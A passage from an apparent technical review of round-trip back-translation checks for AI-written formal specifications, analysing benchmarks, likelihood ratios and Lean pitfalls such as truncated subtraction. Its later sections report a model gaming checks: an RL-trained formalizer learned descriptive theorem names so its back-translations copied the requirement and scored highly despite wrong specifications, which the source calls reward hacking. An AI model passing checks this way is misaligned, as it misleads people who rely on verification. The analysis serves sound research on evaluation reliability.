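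Write g(y) for the English that the teacher gives for a formal statement y. The training set then consists of pairs (g(y), y), and the student learns to predict y from g(y). Suppose for simplicity that the teacher always gives the same English for the same statement, and that training succeeds perfectly. Given an English sentence x, the student then reproduces the proportions in the training set:

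```
p(y | x) = share(y) / total share of all y' with g(y') = x    if g(y) = x
p(y | x) = 0                                                  otherwise
```

Here share(y) is the proportion of the training set that consists of y. The student writes only formal statements that the teacher would describe as x. If f(x) is the student's output, then for every English sentence in the training set:

```
g(f(x)) = x
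```

Because the student has learned to invert the teacher, a teacher used as back-translator returns the original sentence every time, and every specification passes. The derivation doesn't use the meaning of the formal statements. The specification f(x) is faithful if the teacher read it correctly and unfaithful if the teacher misread it, but it passes either way, so the likelihood ratio in the earlier calculation is 1.

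In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so n − m = 0 is a theorem whenever n is at most m. A teacher that treats the minus sign as ordinary subtraction translates this theorem as "If n is at most m, then n minus m is zero", which is false in ordinary arithmetic, where 2 minus 3 is −1. From this pair, the student learns to translate plain "minus" as subtraction that stops at zero. When a bank later asks for "the old balance minus the withdrawal", the student writes natural-number subtraction, the teacher translates it back as "minus", and the result matches the bank's request.

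A second formalization doesn't help if the student always picks its most probable output, because it receives the same sentence and writes the same specification again. If the student samples its outputs at random, agreement can be misleading. Suppose the teacher uses "minus" for subtraction on both natural numbers and integers, and 90% of the statements it describes with a given sentence use natural numbers. If the requirement needs integers, the student writes the wrong specification 90% of the time, in both the first and the second formalization. A wrong first specification therefore agrees with the second 90% of the time, but a faithful one agrees only 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1/9, so agreement is evidence against the first specification.

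In real training, the student usually already knows some Lean from earlier training, which may override a bad pair. People also phrase requirements differently from the teacher, so the equation may not hold for their sentences. Occasional slips by the teacher matter less than consistent ones, because the student mostly learns the most common pairing. The specification is sure to pass only if the back-translator is the teacher or shares its misreading. A back-translator that reads the specification correctly and spells out what it means can still expose the error.

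Developers have built large datasets this way. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-4 wrote the English for 332,000 theorems in MMA, a 2023 dataset, for about $3,500, or roughly a cent each. At that price and scale, people can check only a small fraction of the English. The derivation applies to any formalizer trained on MMA, so GPT-4's consistent misreadings could pass to models from other developers.

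In one of the methods Chan and colleagues tried for their own dataset, AI4Math, GPT-4 translated mathlib theorems into English after seeing six worked examples, with each theorem's full proof as context. They trained GPT-2, a small and very old model, on the resulting 348 pairs and tested how well it predicted the human-written formal statements in ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, was 3.12, compared with 3.88 after training on MMA, which is over 150 times larger. Chan and colleagues think the better English explains the difference. That would fit the derivation, in which the student is only as faithful as the teacher, but the datasets also differ in content, and an average loss doesn't show whether GPT-4 misread any particular construct.

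In another method, a single GPT-2 model translated Lean into English, translated its own English back into Lean, and learned from the difference between the new Lean and the original. It therefore met its training target whenever it recovered the original Lean, even if its English misdescribed the statement. Shebzukhov's training method has a similar weakness, because it rewards similarity between the original English and the back-translated English even if the Lean in between is wrong.

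A bad pair does damage even more directly when one model trains on pairs in both directions, as the Lean Workbook model did, because that model learns the misreading for both writing and reading formal statements. Pairs whose English a person wrote avoid the teacher model's misreadings, but they can contain the person's own. Wang and colleagues collected 10,346 such pairs from mathlib by taking theorems with an explanatory comment above them.

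### What has been measured

No one appears to have published a measurement of how often the same model misreads the same construct in both directions, though the experiment would be straightforward. A researcher could give a model requirements in which, say, truncation matters, and count how often it writes the wrong specification. The researcher could then give it the wrong specifications in a fresh conversation, without the requirements, and count how often its back-translation hides the error. Asking the model directly what the expression evaluates to would help show whether it misinterprets the expression or only describes it loosely.

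Karia and colleagues' loop, which translates a formula into English and back, comes closest to measuring shared misreadings. But it counts a misreading as a success when both translations make it, so it measures only the errors they don't share.

Other experiments test whether models notice errors when they see the requirement and the specification together. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a description of one type of error at a time and asked whether a formalization contained it. Across 92 problems and six types of error, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. Both models did poorly on wrong domains, the type that includes using natural numbers where the problem needs integers. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of errors found with the share of reports that are correct, were 0.33 and 0.27 out of 1. Both models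 were judging formalizations for a type of error they had been told about, whereas a back-translator gets no warning about what to look for.

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) found in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* that a model can use a mistranslation consistently throughout a piece of work. In one logic problem, DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max *adores*. The model stated this interpretation in its reasoning trace, but Claude Opus 4.5, acting as judge, still missed the change. Kim and colleagues did not translate the result back into English. An accurate back-translation would have contained the word "adores", which might have made the error easier to spot.

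Recent models may rarely make the Lean-specific mistakes in the table when they write specifications themselves. Sosso and colleagues also examined specifications that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for the 161 tasks in their benchmark, and found only two Lean-specific errors, neither involving arithmetic or precedence. Most of the other errors were missing constraints, like the missing same-elements condition in the sorting example. Claude made most of these diagnoses itself, so it could have overlooked a misreading it had also made when writing the specifications. But it also tried to prove in Lean that its specifications were equivalent to the human-written ones, and such a proof depends on what subtraction means in Lean, regardless of how Claude reads it. The tasks were short, familiar programming exercises, so the result may not carry over to advanced mathematics. If it does, the errors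 that a capable formalizer and back-translator are most likely to share are missing conditions that both take for granted.

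## How well do round-trip checks catch specifications that are wrong?

Researchers have tested round-trip checks on *planted errors*, which a researcher puts into a correct specification, and on *natural errors*, which a formalizer makes while trying to express a requirement. Nothing in particular would lead a back-translator to repeat a planted error, but it may well share the misunderstanding behind a natural one. A check can therefore do well on planted errors and still miss many natural ones.

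### Planted errors

Sun and colleagues built a test set, CloverBench, from 60 short textbook programs in Dafny. Each program has code, formal annotations and an English description, which serves as the requirement. They checked the originals by hand and made four damaged versions of each. One of *Clover*'s six checks is the back-translation check described earlier, with GPT-4 as both back-translator and judge. This check correctly accepted all 60 originals but was much less accurate on the damaged versions.

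| Damaged part | Rejected with one attempt | Rejected with ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| English description | 42 of 60 (70%) | 34 of 60 (57%) |
| Annotations, weakened | 24 of 60 (40%) | 13 of 60 (22%) |
| Annotations and description, weakened together | 24 of 60 (40%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |
| Annotations and code | 42 of 60 (70%) | 27 of 60 (45%) |

The published table prints 24 of 60 as 60%, although it is 40%. With one attempt, the check therefore accepted 30% to 40% of each class, not 30% to 60% as printed. Extra attempts make the check more lenient, because a specification passes if any attempt succeeds.

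The third row is not a fair test of this check, because annotations and a description that both lose the same condition often still agree, and a judge asked only whether they match should accept them. In the other three classes, the check accepted 72 of 180 wrong pairs with one attempt and 106 with ten. It accepted every original, so it was 2.5 times as likely to accept an original as one of these wrong pairs with one attempt, and 1.7 times as likely with ten.

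*Clover* as a whole rejected all 240 damaged versions, even with ten attempts, and accepted 45 of the 60 originals with one attempt and 52 with ten. But the check that contributed most, in which Dafny compares the annotations with a fresh set written from the English description, involves no back-translation. This check alone rejected 221 of the 240 with one attempt, so the perfect rejection rate is weak evidence for back-translation.

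Amster and colleagues used most of CloverBench in a benchmark of 3,234 items, each a requirement paired with a specification. It has 362 items in Dafny, and the rest are in the proof assistants Lean (1,296), Isabelle (920) and Rocq (656). The proof-assistant items come from problems in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The researchers made wrong versions of these items by applying fixed rules, such as negating the theorem or replacing "for all" with "there exists". In Lean they also changed numbers and swapped strict inequalities for non-strict ones.

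If a benchmark of this kind edits every wrong specification and leaves every faithful one untouched, a judge can score well by spotting edits, without understanding either text. Amster and colleagues prevented this by also editing faithful specifications in ways that preserve their meaning, such as rewriting P as "not not P" or "true and P". These controls account for 1,029 of the 1,854 faithful items. Dafny and Lean each proved that the controls in their own language are equivalent to the originals. For the Isabelle and Rocq controls, equivalence rests on a general logical argument for each rewriting rule.

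In their round trip, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a blind back-translation and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared it with the requirement. They tested this against two simpler methods, in which Sonnet saw the requirement and the specification together in a single call and answered yes or no. In the "informed" version, Sonnet also received the round-trip judge's list of harmless rewrites and common errors. Without this version, a better prompt could explain the round trip's advantage. The scores below are the average of the percentage of faithful specifications accepted and the percentage of wrong ones caught.

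| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Informed single call | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Round trip, judge also sees the specification | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Round trip | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The round trip beat the informed single call by 4.2 to 6.0 points, but the advantage depended on the judge. With the strongest judge tested, a version of the round trip that also showed the judge the specification scored within a point of the informed single call.

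Most of the gain came from accepting more faithful specifications. Depending on the language, the informed single call accepted between 66.5% and 85.6% of them, and the round trip accepted between 77.8% and 91.7%. Acceptance rose for both the controls and the untouched originals. The round trip caught slightly more of the wrong specifications than the single call in Dafny (94.5% versus 92.3%), but up to 3.3 percentage points fewer in Isabelle and Rocq. In Lean, it caught 88.4%, compared with 95.9% for the single call.

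Of the 665 wrong Lean statements, the informed single call accepted about 27 and the round trip about 77, nearly three times as many. The round trip still made fewer mistakes overall, because it wrongly rejected only about 80 faithful statements, against about 186 for the single call. But a pass from the single call was stronger evidence that a statement was faithful. The published scores imply that the single call accepted about 70.5% of faithful Lean statements and 4.1% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 17. The round trip's ratio was 7.5. In Dafny, a pass from the round trip was the stronger evidence, with a ratio of about 17, against about 11 for the single call.

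The types of error may explain why Lean's results differ. About half of its wrong statements differ from the original only in a number or in the strictness of an inequality, and a paraphrase can easily blur such details. Outright negations, which are hard to miss, make up 92% of the wrong statements in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq. Amster and colleagues also note that changing a number or an inequality occasionally leaves the meaning unchanged, so some of the Lean "errors" may be harmless.

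### What a planted error tests

Planted errors measure how accurately the back-translator reads and how carefully the judge compares. They could also show how often a back-translator misreads a construct such as natural-number subtraction. They can't show how often a formalizer writes that construct by mistake, and a shared misreading produces a false pass only when both happen. The rules used to plant errors in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq don't introduce constructs of this kind. They alter negations, quantifiers, numbers and inequalities, which models have seen very often in ordinary mathematics and code.

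### Natural errors in Lean statements

Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, compared three checks on Lean versions of problems from China's university entrance examination. They used a subset of their benchmark in which they had kept some wrong statements written by language models, and people labelled each statement. All three checks used DeepSeek-V3 as their only language model. The first, a round trip, translated the Lean back into English and compared the result with the original problem. The second, a direct judge, was given the problem and the Lean statement together. The third, LeanScorer, broke the problem into conditions and conclusions and compared each with the Lean.

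They report precision, the share of positive verdicts that are right, and recall, the share of positive items that the method finds. They do not state clearly whether "positive" means that a statement is faithful or that it is wrong, and the two readings lead to very different conclusions about the round trip.

In the paper's recall figures, "positive" most likely means faithful. The paper suggests that "residual false positives" from LeanScorer may partly explain why provers sometimes did better on model-written statements than on human-written ones. That makes sense only if a false positive is a wrong statement that the check accepted. The paper also criticizes simple model judgments for failing to capture subtle errors, but if "positive" meant wrong, the simple judge would have found every wrong statement. One sentence does suggest that "positive" means wrong, because it explains the round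 trip's low recall as "missing a substantial number of inconsistencies".

On that reading, we can calculate how many wrong statements each method accepted for every 100 faithful statements in the sample. The direct judge accepted all 100 faithful statements, which made up 73% of everything it accepted. It therefore accepted about 137 statements, of which about 37 were wrong. The same calculation gives the other rows.

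| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Faithful accepted | Wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 73% | 100% | 0.85 | 100 | 37 |
| Round trip | 93% | 50% | 0.65 | 50 | 4 |
| LeanScorer | 94% | 89% | 0.92 | 89 | 6 |

The round trip has the worst F1 score, but it passed only about a tenth as many wrong statements as the direct judge. Since the sample must contain at least 37 wrong statements per 100 faithful ones, the round trip passed at most about 10% of the wrong ones. It also rejected half the faithful statements, so its likelihood ratio was at least about 5. A judge that accepted everything would get the same results as the direct judge if 73% of the sample were faithful.

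If "positive" instead means wrong, the round trip missed half the wrong statements and its likelihood ratio was about 2. Even on the more favourable interpretation, the result is weak evidence about shared misreadings, because the wrong statements may not have come from DeepSeek-V3. Yu and colleagues also don't give the sample size.

A second result, by contrast, suggests that round-trip checks can miss most wrong specifications. In Yousefzadeh and Cao's comparison, automatic grading gave one formalizer 97% and expert grading gave it 67%. *SemantEq* (2026) describes their automatic grader as a back-translation judge, so it appears to have been checking a round trip. If the judge and the expert graded the same statements, the expert rejected 33 of every 100 and the judge rejected only 3. At least 30 of the 33 wrong statements, or about 91%, must then have passed the judge. The calculation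 does not hold if the two figures describe different selections of the formalizer's output.

Language models that judge formal statements directly, without back-translation, can also miss natural errors even when their precision is high. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models judged Lean statements against their requirements in this way, and human reviewers confirmed 111 of the 116 statements that the models agreed were faithful. That is a precision of 96%, but most of the statements were faithful to begin with. In one batch of 59, the reviewers found 12 wrong statements, six of which had not compiled. The models had accepted two of the six that did compile, a miss rate of one third.

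The reviewers also missed at least one error. One accepted statement used `HasSum`, which looks like the ordinary claim that an infinite series has a certain sum. For real numbers, Lean's version also implies that the series still converges when every term is replaced by its absolute value, which the requirement did not assume. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … has a sum in the ordinary sense but does not meet this condition. The models had agreed that the statement was faithful, most of the reviewers had confirmed it, and only a later check in Lean exposed the mistake. A back-translator that rendered `HasSum` as "has the sum" would also have hidden it.

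### Natural errors in legal rules

Amrollahi and colleagues ran their solver-based loop on Texas traffic and wildlife rules. Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 did all three translations, so any errors were the models' own. The researchers had no trusted specifications to compare against, so they instead had a small language model compare each original rule with its back-translation. They counted a rule as having drifted if this model classed the two texts as contradictory or unrelated.

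Before any repair, 39 of the 258 rules that passed the solver's check had drifted (15.1%), compared with 47 of the 195 that failed (24.1%). These counts combine both models and both areas of law.

| Rules and model | Drift among passing rules | Drift among failing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 9.4% | 13.6% |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 13.7% | 34.6% |
| Wildlife, Claude | 24.2% | 45.5% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 20.0% | 37.5% |

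In all four rows, failing rules drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as passing ones, though each failing group has only 11 to 26 rules. Amrollahi and colleagues conclude that formal equivalence predicts faithfulness, but the prediction is weak. Even if drift perfectly identified unfaithful specifications, 60% of the faithful specifications and 45% of the unfaithful ones would have passed before repair, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. After repair, the figures would be 86% and 71%, a ratio of about 1.2.

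Drift is also a poor proxy for unfaithfulness because it compares the rule with the back-translation, not with the specification. If the specification is faithful but the back-translator leaves out an exception, the back-translation differs from the rule, which may register as drift. The second formalization will probably lack the exception too, so the solver reports a difference even though the original specification is right. Some of the association between drift and the solver's verdict may therefore come from bad back-translations. The drift score also cannot reveal the errors that matter most here, which are misreadings shared by both translators. In that case, the back-translation matches the rule and the two specifications agree, although both are wrong.

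A small human check avoids this difficulty. One annotator, an author with training in formal methods, read 25 rules and their specifications from the Claude runs without seeing the solver's verdicts.

| Solver's verdict | Faithful | One detail wrong | Seriously wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed (14 rules) | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Failed (11 rules) | 8 | 3 | 0 |

The annotator judged 7% of the passing specifications and 27% of the failing ones not fully faithful. A difference this large could easily arise by chance. If the four flawed specifications were distributed at random among the 25 rules, the passing group would contain at most one of them about 21% of the time (the one-sided p-value of Fisher's exact test). Amrollahi and colleagues treat the result as indicating a direction rather than a rate.

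The sample also contained no seriously wrong specifications, so it cannot show whether the loop catches them. It is more informative about false alarms, since eight of the 11 specifications that failed the check were faithful. This suggests that most failures came from the back-translation or the second formalization.

### Natural errors in Java assertions

Liu and colleagues tested Monty on 541 tasks, each asking for a formal statement about a Java method. They had trusted formal answers, so they could measure correctness directly. A model wrote five candidates per task, and Monty returned one of them or none. Precision is the share of returned specifications that were equivalent to the trusted answer. The baseline always returned the model's first candidate.

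With Qwen2.5-Coder, a fairly small model, precision rose from 75.0% to 91.6% on the main set of 416 tasks and from 64.1% to 85.2% on 39 tasks with requirements written by a person. With the larger GPT-oss-120B, it rose from 85.3% to 92.8% on the main set and from 74.4% to 86.8% on the 39 tasks. The requirements in the main set may be unusually clear, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them from the trusted formal statements.

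Much of Qwen's gain came from Monty withholding answers. Qwen's first candidates were correct on 25 of the 39 tasks and wrong on 14. Monty returned a correct specification for 23 tasks, a wrong one for 4, and nothing for the other 12. Withholding answers is worthwhile here if a wrong specification does more harm than a missing one.

These gains come from the whole system, which also runs each candidate on generated inputs and, in a few cases, asks a simulated user who knows the right answer. Liu and colleagues tested the back-translation check separately, using AUC to measure how well its scores separated correct candidates from wrong ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). With GPT-oss as the underlying model, a simple round trip scored 0.610, no better than the 0.622 for a direct judge shown both texts. Monty's check, which compares the texts clause by clause and gives the judge information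 about the method, did somewhat better, at 0.659.

At the threshold Monty uses, the check accepted 99.2% of GPT-oss's correct candidates on the main set, and 88.1% of the candidates it accepted were correct. Without the check, about 85% of the model's first candidates were correct. If that share holds for all five candidates, the check accepted roughly three quarters of the wrong ones, so a correct candidate was only about 1.3 times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one (the likelihood ratio). For Qwen, the estimated acceptance rate for wrong candidates is about 70%, with a similar ratio. These estimates are sensitive to the assumed share, and Liu and colleagues chose a threshold that favours keeping correct candidates. But both estimates are far above the 5.5% and 11.6% that Amster and colleagues found for planted errors in Dafny and Lean.

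The check separated candidates best, with an AUC of 0.744, on 66 tasks whose requirements deliberately described incorrect or misleading behaviour. Liu and colleagues observe that models tend to write specifications that look valid even when the requirement asks for something else. These errors are easier to catch because an accurate back-translation describes ordinary behaviour, which visibly conflicts with the unusual requirement.

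### Comparing the two kinds of error

The table sorts the studies by where the errors came from. It includes the study described earlier in which Dai and colleagues ran the longer loop on specifications that the same model had written.

| Study | Origin of the errors | Back-translator | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, back-translation check | planted | GPT-4 | 2.5 |
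| Amster and colleagues | planted | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17 (Dafny), 7.5 (Lean) |
| Yu and colleagues | natural, from unspecified models | DeepSeek-V3 | at least 5, or about 2 |
| Amrollahi and colleagues | natural | same model as formalizer | about 1.3 before repair, if drift marks errors |
| Liu and colleagues, back-translation check | natural | same model as formalizer | about 1.3 (estimate) |
| Dai and colleagues | natural | same model as formalizer | 1.3 to 3.3 |

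The ratios run from about 1.3 to 3.3 when the same model made the errors and translated them back, well below the 7.5 and 17 that Amster and colleagues found for planted errors. Shared misreadings could explain the gap, but there are other possible explanations. The weak result for *Clover*'s planted errors shows that a lenient judge can produce a low ratio without any shared misreading, and Monty's judge was lenient by design. In the two studies that use the longer loop, a wrong specification also passes if it is translated accurately. Natural errors may also be harder to see. A capable formalizer rarely negates a whole theorem by accident, so its mistakes tend to be subtler than many planted ones.

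A fair comparison would run one check, with the same models and prompts, on planted and natural errors from the same tasks. Sun and colleagues came closest, but they ran all six of *Clover*'s checks together. They had GPT-4 write code and annotations from the 60 English descriptions, with 20 tries for each. GPT-4 got 41 programs right at least once. *Clover* accepted a correct answer for 39 of these and never accepted a wrong one, even though GPT-4 was checking its own work.

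That is the most encouraging result on natural errors so far, but it does not show how much the round trip contributed, because Dafny rejects any answer that fails to compile or verify, and the other checks could also have caught each mistake. *Clover* also accepted no wrong programs among 33 that other researchers had translated from Python by hand. It accepted 24 and rejected nine, six of which were wrong. Those six errors were natural too, but people had made them, so GPT-4 was less likely to share them.

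## Can a back-translation match because it copied names or wording?

A back-translator can match the requirement without working out what the specification means. Specifications contain ordinary words in their comments and in the names of theorems, functions, variables and conditions. A verifier ignores what these words mean, but a language model reads them along with the formal text. A formalizer that has just read "sort the list" will probably use the word "sort" somewhere in its specification, and even a back-translator that hasn't seen the requirement can then repeat it.

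### Words that the verifier ignores

Suppose the requirement is "Sort the list in ascending order", and a formalizer writes this invented Dafny specification, with a helper named isSorted:

```
predicate isSorted(s: seq<int>)
{
  forall i :: 0 < i < |s| ==> s[0] <= s[i]
}

method Sort(input: seq<int>) returns (output: seq<int>)
  ensures isSorted(output)
  ensures multiset(output) == multiset(input)
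```

The body of isSorted checks only that the first element is no larger than any later one, so it accepts the list 1, 3, 2. A program can meet the specification by moving the smallest element to the front and leaving the others in any order. A back-translator that relies on the names will write, "The method returns the elements of the input in sorted order," and the judge will find no difference from the requirement.

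Now replace every name that the formalizer chose:

```
predicate f0(x: seq<int>)
{
  forall i :: 0 < i < |x| ==> x[0] <= x[i]
}

method f1(x: seq<int>) returns (y: seq<int>)
  ensures f0(y)
  ensures multiset(y) == multiset(x)
```

Dafny treats the two versions alike because the same programs satisfy both. But the back-translator now has to read the body of f0. It may write, "The method returns a rearrangement of x in which the first element is no larger than any other," and a judge can see that this does not describe sorting.

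Such renaming is safe only for names that the specification introduces. Logicians call two statements alpha-equivalent if they differ only in the names of their bound variables. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) gives a prompt for rewriting Lean theorems in this way, which renames variables and hypotheses but keeps the theorem's name. A round-trip check would have to change the theorem's name as well, because that name is often a short English summary of the requirement. A name such as `Nat.choose` can't be safely changed, because it refers to a definition in Lean's library, and the statement would then refer to something else or to nothing.

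Comments can reveal even more than names. PutnamBench, a collection of competition problems in several formal languages, places the English problem directly above the formal theorem, so a back-translator given the whole file also receives the requirement. Amster and colleagues, who built most of their benchmark from this collection, remove the English from the formal text when they extract it. They also delete the program code from their Dafny items, because a model could infer the purpose from the code without reading the contract.

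### How strongly names mislead models

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) used a test called Face/Off to measure how strongly names influence models' reading of code. They took functions with known descriptions and renamed the identifiers without changing what the code does. One version used placeholders such as func0 and var0, and another used names from an unrelated function. The models were shown the code and chose between its correct description and the unrelated function's. Guessing would score 50%.

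| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Placeholder names barely lowered the scores of the last three models in the table, so these models could identify the right description from the code alone. Misleading names still lowered their scores by 20 to 25 percentage points.

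Shen and colleagues also had models write summaries, which is closer to back-translation than choosing one is. With misleading names, the models' one-sentence summaries resembled the unrelated function's description more than chance would explain, though they still resembled the correct one more. In one code-completion example, GPT-3.5-turbo received the beginning of a function that computes the mean absolute deviation of a list. It completed the function correctly with the original names and with placeholders. When the function was named even_odd_count, the model wrote code that counts even and odd numbers.

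Replacing a function name lowered the quality of the summaries more than replacing a parameter or variable name, even though a function name appears only about once in each piece of code. In a specification, the function or theorem name is also the name most likely to repeat the requirement.

These results may overstate the risk for current systems, since all four models in the table date from 2024. Names also mattered much less in a separate test, where three models had to give the type of a variable that the surrounding code already determined. Changing the names shifted their accuracy by at most 3.2 points, in no consistent direction. On the other hand, Face/Off took its misleading names from unrelated code, so the conflict was often obvious. The name isSorted is nearly right for its body, which may make the conflict harder to notice.

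There is less evidence on newer models. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) is a case study in which Claude Opus 4.6 made deliberately scrambled code readable again but kept wrong, plausible names. A model can keep a bad name and still understand the code, so this doesn't prove that Claude misread it. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and found more high-confidence errors where misleading names disrupted their reading.

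In an example from Amster and colleagues, however, the back-translation followed the contract rather than the method's name. The requirement is to remove the front element of an array, and the method is named remove_front, but the contract specifies removing the last element. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the name and still wrote that the result contains "all elements except the last one".

Their results on Dafny suggest this was not a lucky case. In 120 of the 182 wrong Dafny items, the contract had changed but the method kept its name, so the name still fitted the requirement. The round trip missed about ten wrong Dafny items in total. Even if all ten belonged to this group, it caught about 110 of the 120, or 92%. However, none of the underlying programs has a helper function. Everything the contract promises is written out in the contract, so a name like isSorted could not stand in for a definition.

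### Leaks from the vocabulary and the file

A theorem name that summarizes the requirement reveals part of it even to a blind back-translator. Nobody seems to have measured how much this partial leak matters. When Amster and colleagues showed the back-translator the whole requirement, the share of wrong items caught fell by the 6.0 to 8.8 points mentioned earlier, but the check's overall score fell by only 0.8 to 3.0 points. The overall score also counts the faithful items accepted, which did not fall. An evaluation that reports only an overall score can therefore hide much of the drop in wrong items caught.

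Amster and colleagues also found a leak in their benchmark. Each item's identifier showed how they had made it, such as abs__C1 for one class of wrong Dafny items, or a Putnam problem number followed by "control" for a harmless rewrite. An early version of the tool gave this identifier to both the back-translator and the judge as the specification's name, but didn't give it to the simpler comparison method. The researchers couldn't tell whether the leak had raised or lowered the scores, because a model that relies on the label "control" accepts items that it should accept anyway. They shortened the identifiers and ran everything again.

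The legal experiment of Amrollahi and colleagues uses a fixed vocabulary of close to 200 predicates (named properties and relations), and the back-translator tends to copy their names. Suppose a rule concerns parked vehicles, the vocabulary contains both isParked and isStopped, and the formalizer wrongly picks isStopped. The back-translator writes "if the vehicle isStopped", the second formalization copies the name from that sentence, and the solver finds the two specifications equivalent, although neither later step had to interpret the name. A paraphrase such as "if the vehicle is not moving" would also have preserved the error, but the second formalization would then have required choosing a predicate, so the two versions might have differed.

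Copied names also affect the comparison between the rule and its back-translation. Amrollahi and colleagues report that the names make the back-translation wordier than the rule, so the small model that compares the two often classes the back-translation as stricter, even when the specification is faithful. They also note that models of this type are known to be biased towards lexical overlap, meaning that they can take shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from another. Copying can therefore also make a wrong specification look faithful.

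### What happens when a match earns a reward

In the cases so far, the formalizer had no reason to choose names that help it pass. Training can supply one. Shebzukhov trained a formalizer with two billion parameters by reinforcement learning, in which a model becomes more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. In the notation used earlier, where x is the requirement, y the specification and g(y) its back-translation, the reward is:

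```
reward(x, y) = cos(e(x), e(g(y)))
```

The function e is a small language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The specification affects the reward only through its back-translation, so the reward does not depend on whether the specification compiles.

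For each requirement, the formalizer wrote eight specifications, and the training step compared them with one another:

```
advantage = (reward − mean reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight
```

Training made specifications with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose all eight specifications have the same formal content, but four have a plain name and score 0.718, while the other four have a descriptive name and score 1.000. The mean is 0.859 and the standard deviation is 0.141, so the plain name gets an advantage of −1 and the descriptive name gets +1. The training step then teaches the model to use the descriptive name but nothing about formalization.

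Those two rewards are real scores from a problem that Shebzukhov kept out of training. The requirement is that for every nonnegative integer k, there are positive integers a < b < c with k = a² + b² − c². Before reinforcement learning, the formalizer named its theorem "prove". Afterwards, it wrote the same formula under the name "prove_for_every_nonnegative_integer_k", and the back-translation was a copy of the requirement and scored 1.000.

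The specification is wrong in both versions. It uses natural numbers, and in Lean, subtracting natural numbers never gives a result below zero. For k = 0, only numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 meet the requirement, but the specification also accepts 1, 2 and 3, because Lean evaluates 1 + 4 − 9 as 0.

With reinforcement learning, the average score rose from 0.513 to 0.669 on 700 held-out problems and from 0.422 to 0.561 on PutnamBench. Shebzukhov prints the outputs for nine problems before and after reinforcement learning. Of these, the four that scored highest afterwards each contain an error that was also there beforehand.

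| Requirement | Score before | Score after | Error in the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = a² + b² − c² has a solution | 0.718 | 1.000 | Subtraction stops at zero |
| If a/b + c/d < 1 (and a + c ≤ 1982), then 1 − a/b − c/d > 1/1983³ | 0.590 | 0.988 | Division rounds down, so the conclusion becomes 1 > 0 |
| The area ½ab of a right triangle with integer sides is not a perfect square | 0.419 | 0.952 | 1/2 is 0, so the statement says that 0 is not a perfect square |
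| Find the smallest n that satisfies a condition on fractions | 0.586 | 0.937 | It gives 1993 as the answer, but the right answer is 3987 |

The first three rows contain the Lean-specific errors described earlier, which the back-translations do not expose. In the triangle problem, even the dataset's reference formalization divides 1 by 2 in the integers. In the last row, the back-translation does expose the error by stating the answer 1993, which the requirement never mentions, but this barely lowers the similarity score.

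The fifth-highest score, 0.923, went to a faithful statement about a sum of binomial coefficients. Before reinforcement learning, the formalizer had written the same formula under a different name, "Nat.choose_sum", and scored 0.311. An unfaithful specification scored 1.000, higher than either version.

The scores were low because the back-translator responded to the earlier formalizer's Lean with more Lean, not English, in all nine problems. When given Lean from the formalizer after reinforcement learning, it wrote English for seven of them, which scored between 0.79 and 1.00, and Lean for the other two, which scored 0.22 and 0.27. Shebzukhov observes that the trained formalizer gives theorems and hypotheses meaningful names, which help the back-translator recover the original. Part of the rise in the averages may therefore come from names prompting the back-translator to write English instead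 of Lean. Shebzukhov chose the examples by hand, so they don't show how large that part is.

Shebzukhov reports cases where the back-translator repeats the requirement word for word, regardless of the quality of the Lean. Shebzukhov calls them "a clear instance of reward hacking", meaning that the model gets the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage, and therefore trusts the gain on PutnamBench more, because its problems are more varied. But two of the four wrong specifications in the table come from PutnamBench. The only measure that used reference formalizations got slightly worse, with the prediction error rising from 0.680 to 0.691.

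The same frozen back-translator supplied both the training reward and the final score. Shebzukhov acknowledges this and argues that the back-translator's errors affect all the formalizers equally, so mainly the absolute scores may be too high. But the comparison between formalizers is probably biased too, because only the one trained by reinforcement learning could adapt to this back-translator, over 323 training steps. A fairer test would use a back-translator that had no part in the training and would replace the names before scoring.

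Machine translation researchers had already found the same weakness in round-trip scores. *Quality Estimation Using Round-trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings* (2021) describes an experiment in which the similarity between a sentence and its round-trip version correlated at only 0.07 with human ratings. One cause was that the forward translator sometimes failed and copied the English sentence unchanged. The return step then had nothing to translate, so the score was perfect.

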